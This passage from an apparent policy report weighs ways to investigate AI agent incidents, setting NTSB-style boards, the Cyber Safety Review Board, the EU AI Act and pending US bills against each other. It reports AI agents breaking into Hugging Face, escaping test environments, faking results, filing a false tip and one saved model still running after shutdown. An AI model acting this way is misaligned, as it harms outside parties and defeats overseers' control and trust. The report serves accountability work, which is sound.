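The outsiders also had little leverage to negotiate the terms. If they had refused, OpenAI could have published its own account alone or invited someone else, and anyone who wants access to the next incident has a reason not to offend the company. Nothing in METR's report suggests that this softened its findings, which are often unflattering to OpenAI, but readers shouldn't have to rely on the character of the people involved. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026)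 notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. That would solve many of the practical problems if the companies keep the promise after an embarrassing incident.

### Investigators who can compel evidence

Several public bodies with legal powers are looking into the incident. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California's attorney general has already served a subpoena.

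Nguyen and colleagues worry that investigators in these inquiries will concentrate on why a model misbehaved, and so treat the incident as a strange new event that nobody could have foreseen, which is how the company would like to present it. They want investigators to begin with managers' decisions. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, two days after it had found intruders with administrator rights on its server. It took three days to shut down the research models after learning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and on 29 July it found one saved version still running.

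This criticism applies to the METR inquiry's terms, which covered the agents' behaviour in detail but left out the company's safeguards. Studying model behaviour is still useful. Other developers can apply METR's finding that impossible tasks encouraged cheating, and the finding also involves a human decision, because somebody at OpenAI chose those tasks. Air accident reports often cover a pilot's error, the training that made it likely and the regulator that approved the training.

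The public inquiries can demand documents that METR never saw. They can also question people without the company's permission, which may matter because OpenAI has fired three researchers who, according to Nguyen and colleagues, had raised alarms about its internal processes. But an attorney general investigates whether someone broke the law. The case may end in a settlement that keeps most of the evidence confidential, and nobody has to explain to other developers how to avoid the same failure.

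Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts. In a Guardian article quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they say that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They propose a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It could investigate only after a clearly defined trigger, and only that incident. It would also take priority over other agencies, so that companies wouldn't have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

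### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for cyberattacks. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a cyber review board. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes it as modelled on the NTSB. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in February 2022 under the Department of Homeland Security. Its members came from government and private companies and kept their ordinary jobs.

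The board's best-known report covered a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The State Department noticed the attack because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than most customers received, and one of the department's analysts had written a rule that raised an alarm when an unfamiliar program opened mailboxes. In September 2023 Microsoft explained publicly how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Microsoft later found that it had no evidence for part of this explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

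The board's report, published the following month, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Even so, the board, which had no subpoena powers, obtained a correction that customers and journalists could not, and published findings that a large government supplier must have disliked.

The board's review of Microsoft succeeded partly because the company cooperated. In January 2024 a Senate committee heard arguments about whether the board should be able to compel evidence. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told senators that a subpoena would be useful where a company had profits to protect, according to The Washington Times (2024). Another witness, Miller, disagreed. The newspaper also noted that conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid, because security experts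 move between government and companies that sell to it. Heather Adkins, the board's deputy chair, stepped aside from the Microsoft review because she worked for Google, a competitor.

The board could also decline to investigate an incident. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered government networks through a software update. The board instead examined a flaw in a widely used piece of free software and never reviewed SolarWinds.

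In April 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent Congress a draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), to make the board permanent. Its members would have come from the FBI, the National Security Agency and other departments, alongside private experts serving two years in a personal capacity. Congress didn't pass it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees, which ended the board while it was investigating Chinese attacks on US telephone companies. The board had published three reports in just under three years.

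An executive order created the board quickly but couldn't protect it from the next president. A law would have been harder to undo, though Brown's removal from the NTSB suggests that a law doesn't fully protect an investigator either.

### What exists and what Congress may create

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers. The European Commission receives incident reports under the AI Act, and it can also demand documents from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate those models with outside experts, and fine the developers. When the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, a company that supplies such a system will have to investigate serious incidents itself, and it will have to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

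But the Commission is a regulator, and an investigation by the company isn't independent. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Enforcement is also divided between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents make it harder to tell which of these bodies is responsible, and that this could delay action.

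In July 2026, PYMNTS, citing Reuters, noted that the United States had no formal federal framework for disclosing critical AI incidents. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, is considering mandatory incident reports. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him as saying that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". Companies may be less frank with an enforcer of that kind than with an accident investigator.

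SAFE, the August 2026 industry scheme for reporting agent incidents, could start without waiting for Congress. But a coalition of companies can't force an outsider to hand over a log, and its members will sometimes have to judge each other's products.

A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a board closer to the NTSB. The Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members and no regulatory role. It would have subpoena powers and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov. It would also examine near misses and run a voluntary system for reporting them anonymously.

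Representative Morgan Luttrell introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in November 2026 with a Democratic co-sponsor. It would place a similar board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. ExecutiveGov's account of the bill mentions no subpoena power. It would also be awkward for a board inside CISA to investigate the agency, which helps protect government networks. Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid that problem.

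Both bills cover cyber incidents. They would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face but might not cover the false murder tip, since the model submitted it through a public form. They wouldn't cover 40 duplicate refunds.

| | Power to compel | Independence | Scope | Publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Subpoenas, entry and inspection | Separate from the regulator and the companies | Transport accidents | Facts, causes and recommendations | Operating |
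| Cyber Safety Review Board | None | Officials and private experts under a department | Major cyber incidents | Three public reports | Ended in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Document requests, model evaluations and fines | The regulator decides, and companies investigate themselves | Serious incidents with models or systems on the market | No duty to share lessons across the industry | Partly in force, with high-risk duties due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
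| Super Intelligence Force | None in law of its own | Answers to the president | AI policy, including incident reports | Recommendations to the president | Due to report by 1 February 2027 |
| SAFE | None | Industry coalition | Agent incidents | Shared with security experts | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Markey's bill | Subpoenas | Independent board | Major cyber incidents and near misses | Public findings and recommendations | Introduced in September 2026 |
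| ROOT CAUSE Act | No regulatory powers | Board inside CISA | Major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI | Causes and recommendations | Introduced in November 2026 |
| GovAI's proposals | Mandatory reports and investigations | Independent investigators for serious cases | Near misses, training, testing and internal use | Lessons shared across the industry | Recommendations from September 2026 |

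The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

Other bills would cover part of an independent investigator's role. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to report serious safety incidents to the federal government and to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced models, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for federal oversight of the most advanced AI. Singh notes that OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent verification. Checking a company's safety practices doesn't require reconstructing a failure, though both tasks need some of the same access. A draft from Senator Mark Warner, which the U.S. Senate (2026) published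 in July, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Government officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, would choose its members.

GovAI's recommendations go further than any of these. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. It also recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix each failure, and having somebody check that they carried out the plan. This last requirement addresses a weakness of the NTSB, which can recommend a repair but can't require it.

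### Too many cases, secrets and too few experts

A new agency would have to choose which of many incidents to investigate. The Cyber Safety Review Board finished about one report a year. METR's risk report of May 2026 alone documents 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and faked results.

A faster pace is possible. If each investigation took five people three months, 55 people, less than a seventh of the NTSB's staff, could complete 44 investigations in a year. But the number of incidents will probably grow with the number of agents, so an agency would still have to be selective. METR suggests that companies log every incident and that investigators study only the worst in depth. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, the board would publish its criteria and open a case only after a majority vote. That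 would make it harder to pass over an important case without explanation, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did with SolarWinds. Criteria based only on harm would exclude most near misses, so the agency should reserve some capacity for them.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. The way a company trains its models may be both its most valuable secret and a cause of the failure. The NTSB has partly solved this problem for its own investigations. It can examine confidential designs, and the law allows it to disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety, after giving the owner a chance to object in private. An AI investigator could work on the developer's premises, as METR did, and run the model there without taking a copy. It could then publish a finding that a certain kind of training had contributed to the attack. Other researchers couldn't check that finding without seeing the training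 data, so they would have to trust the agency, but they already have to trust OpenAI, which has more to lose.

National security is another reason for secrecy, because a full account of how agents broke into a system could help someone repeat it. But the Cyber Safety Review Board had members from the intelligence agencies and still published useful reports, so not everything has to be secret. For example, investigators can explain that hundreds of agents shared one password without publishing it.

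The shortage of experts may be the most serious practical obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments struggle to pay for the technical knowledge needed to oversee agents. The NTSB lists a lack of specialised AI staff among the obstacles to using AI in its own work.

An agency could borrow some of the people it needs. The BRIDGE AI Act, another House bill that ExecutiveGov describes, would let CISA test a programme for bringing in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. The NTSB's party system goes further and borrows engineers from the company under investigation. That is tolerable because the board can check the engineers' claims against evidence it collected itself, and because the engineers don't write the conclusions. Arnold and Llerena's plan to work with groups such as METR would also help, but those groups are small, and a large incident could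 occupy all their investigators at once.

### Candour and liability

Investigators need people to be honest about their mistakes, including ones they could be sued for. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make that honesty riskier. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack. The bill would also cover companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.

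Suppose this had been the law in May 2026, when a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet against the rules. If the company had reported a near miss the next day, Hugging Face's lawyers could have used the report after the July break-in to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. If nobody had written anything down, the lawyers would have had to prove this from the logs, if they still existed. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell employees to write as little as possible.

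The bill partly addresses this, because its "had reason to know" wording stops a company from escaping liability simply by not looking. Hawley also argues that liability gives companies every incentive to keep their products safe. He has a point, since a company that expects to pay for a break-in will spend more on preventing one.

Legal protection for reports could remove much of the remaining conflict. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme, and says penalties may be justified for negligent or deliberate misreporting. With this protection, the lawyers in the example couldn't use the near-miss report but could still use the logs from May, so OpenAI would have lost little by reporting. If the protection covered the conduct as well as the report, a company could report a danger,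 do nothing about it and avoid liability for the harm it caused.

Similarly, the NTSB's rule keeps the board's conclusions, but not the facts, out of civil suits. The ROOT CAUSE Act would go further by protecting everyone from civil and criminal liability based on the board's findings.

It also matters who receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries, including aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. The next year the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports, and the FAA waives the penalty for most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Pilots and others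 have since sent in well over a million reports. If the Super Intelligence Force both collects companies' reports and enforces the rules, companies may distrust it as pilots distrusted the FAA in 1975.

Aviation companies can still be blamed and punished. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the 737 MAX's MCAS software. Prosecutors based much of their case on internal messages between Boeing pilots, which they obtained through their own investigation. By the time of the settlement, Indonesia's investigators had published their findings on the Lion Air crash, including what the flight recorder showed.
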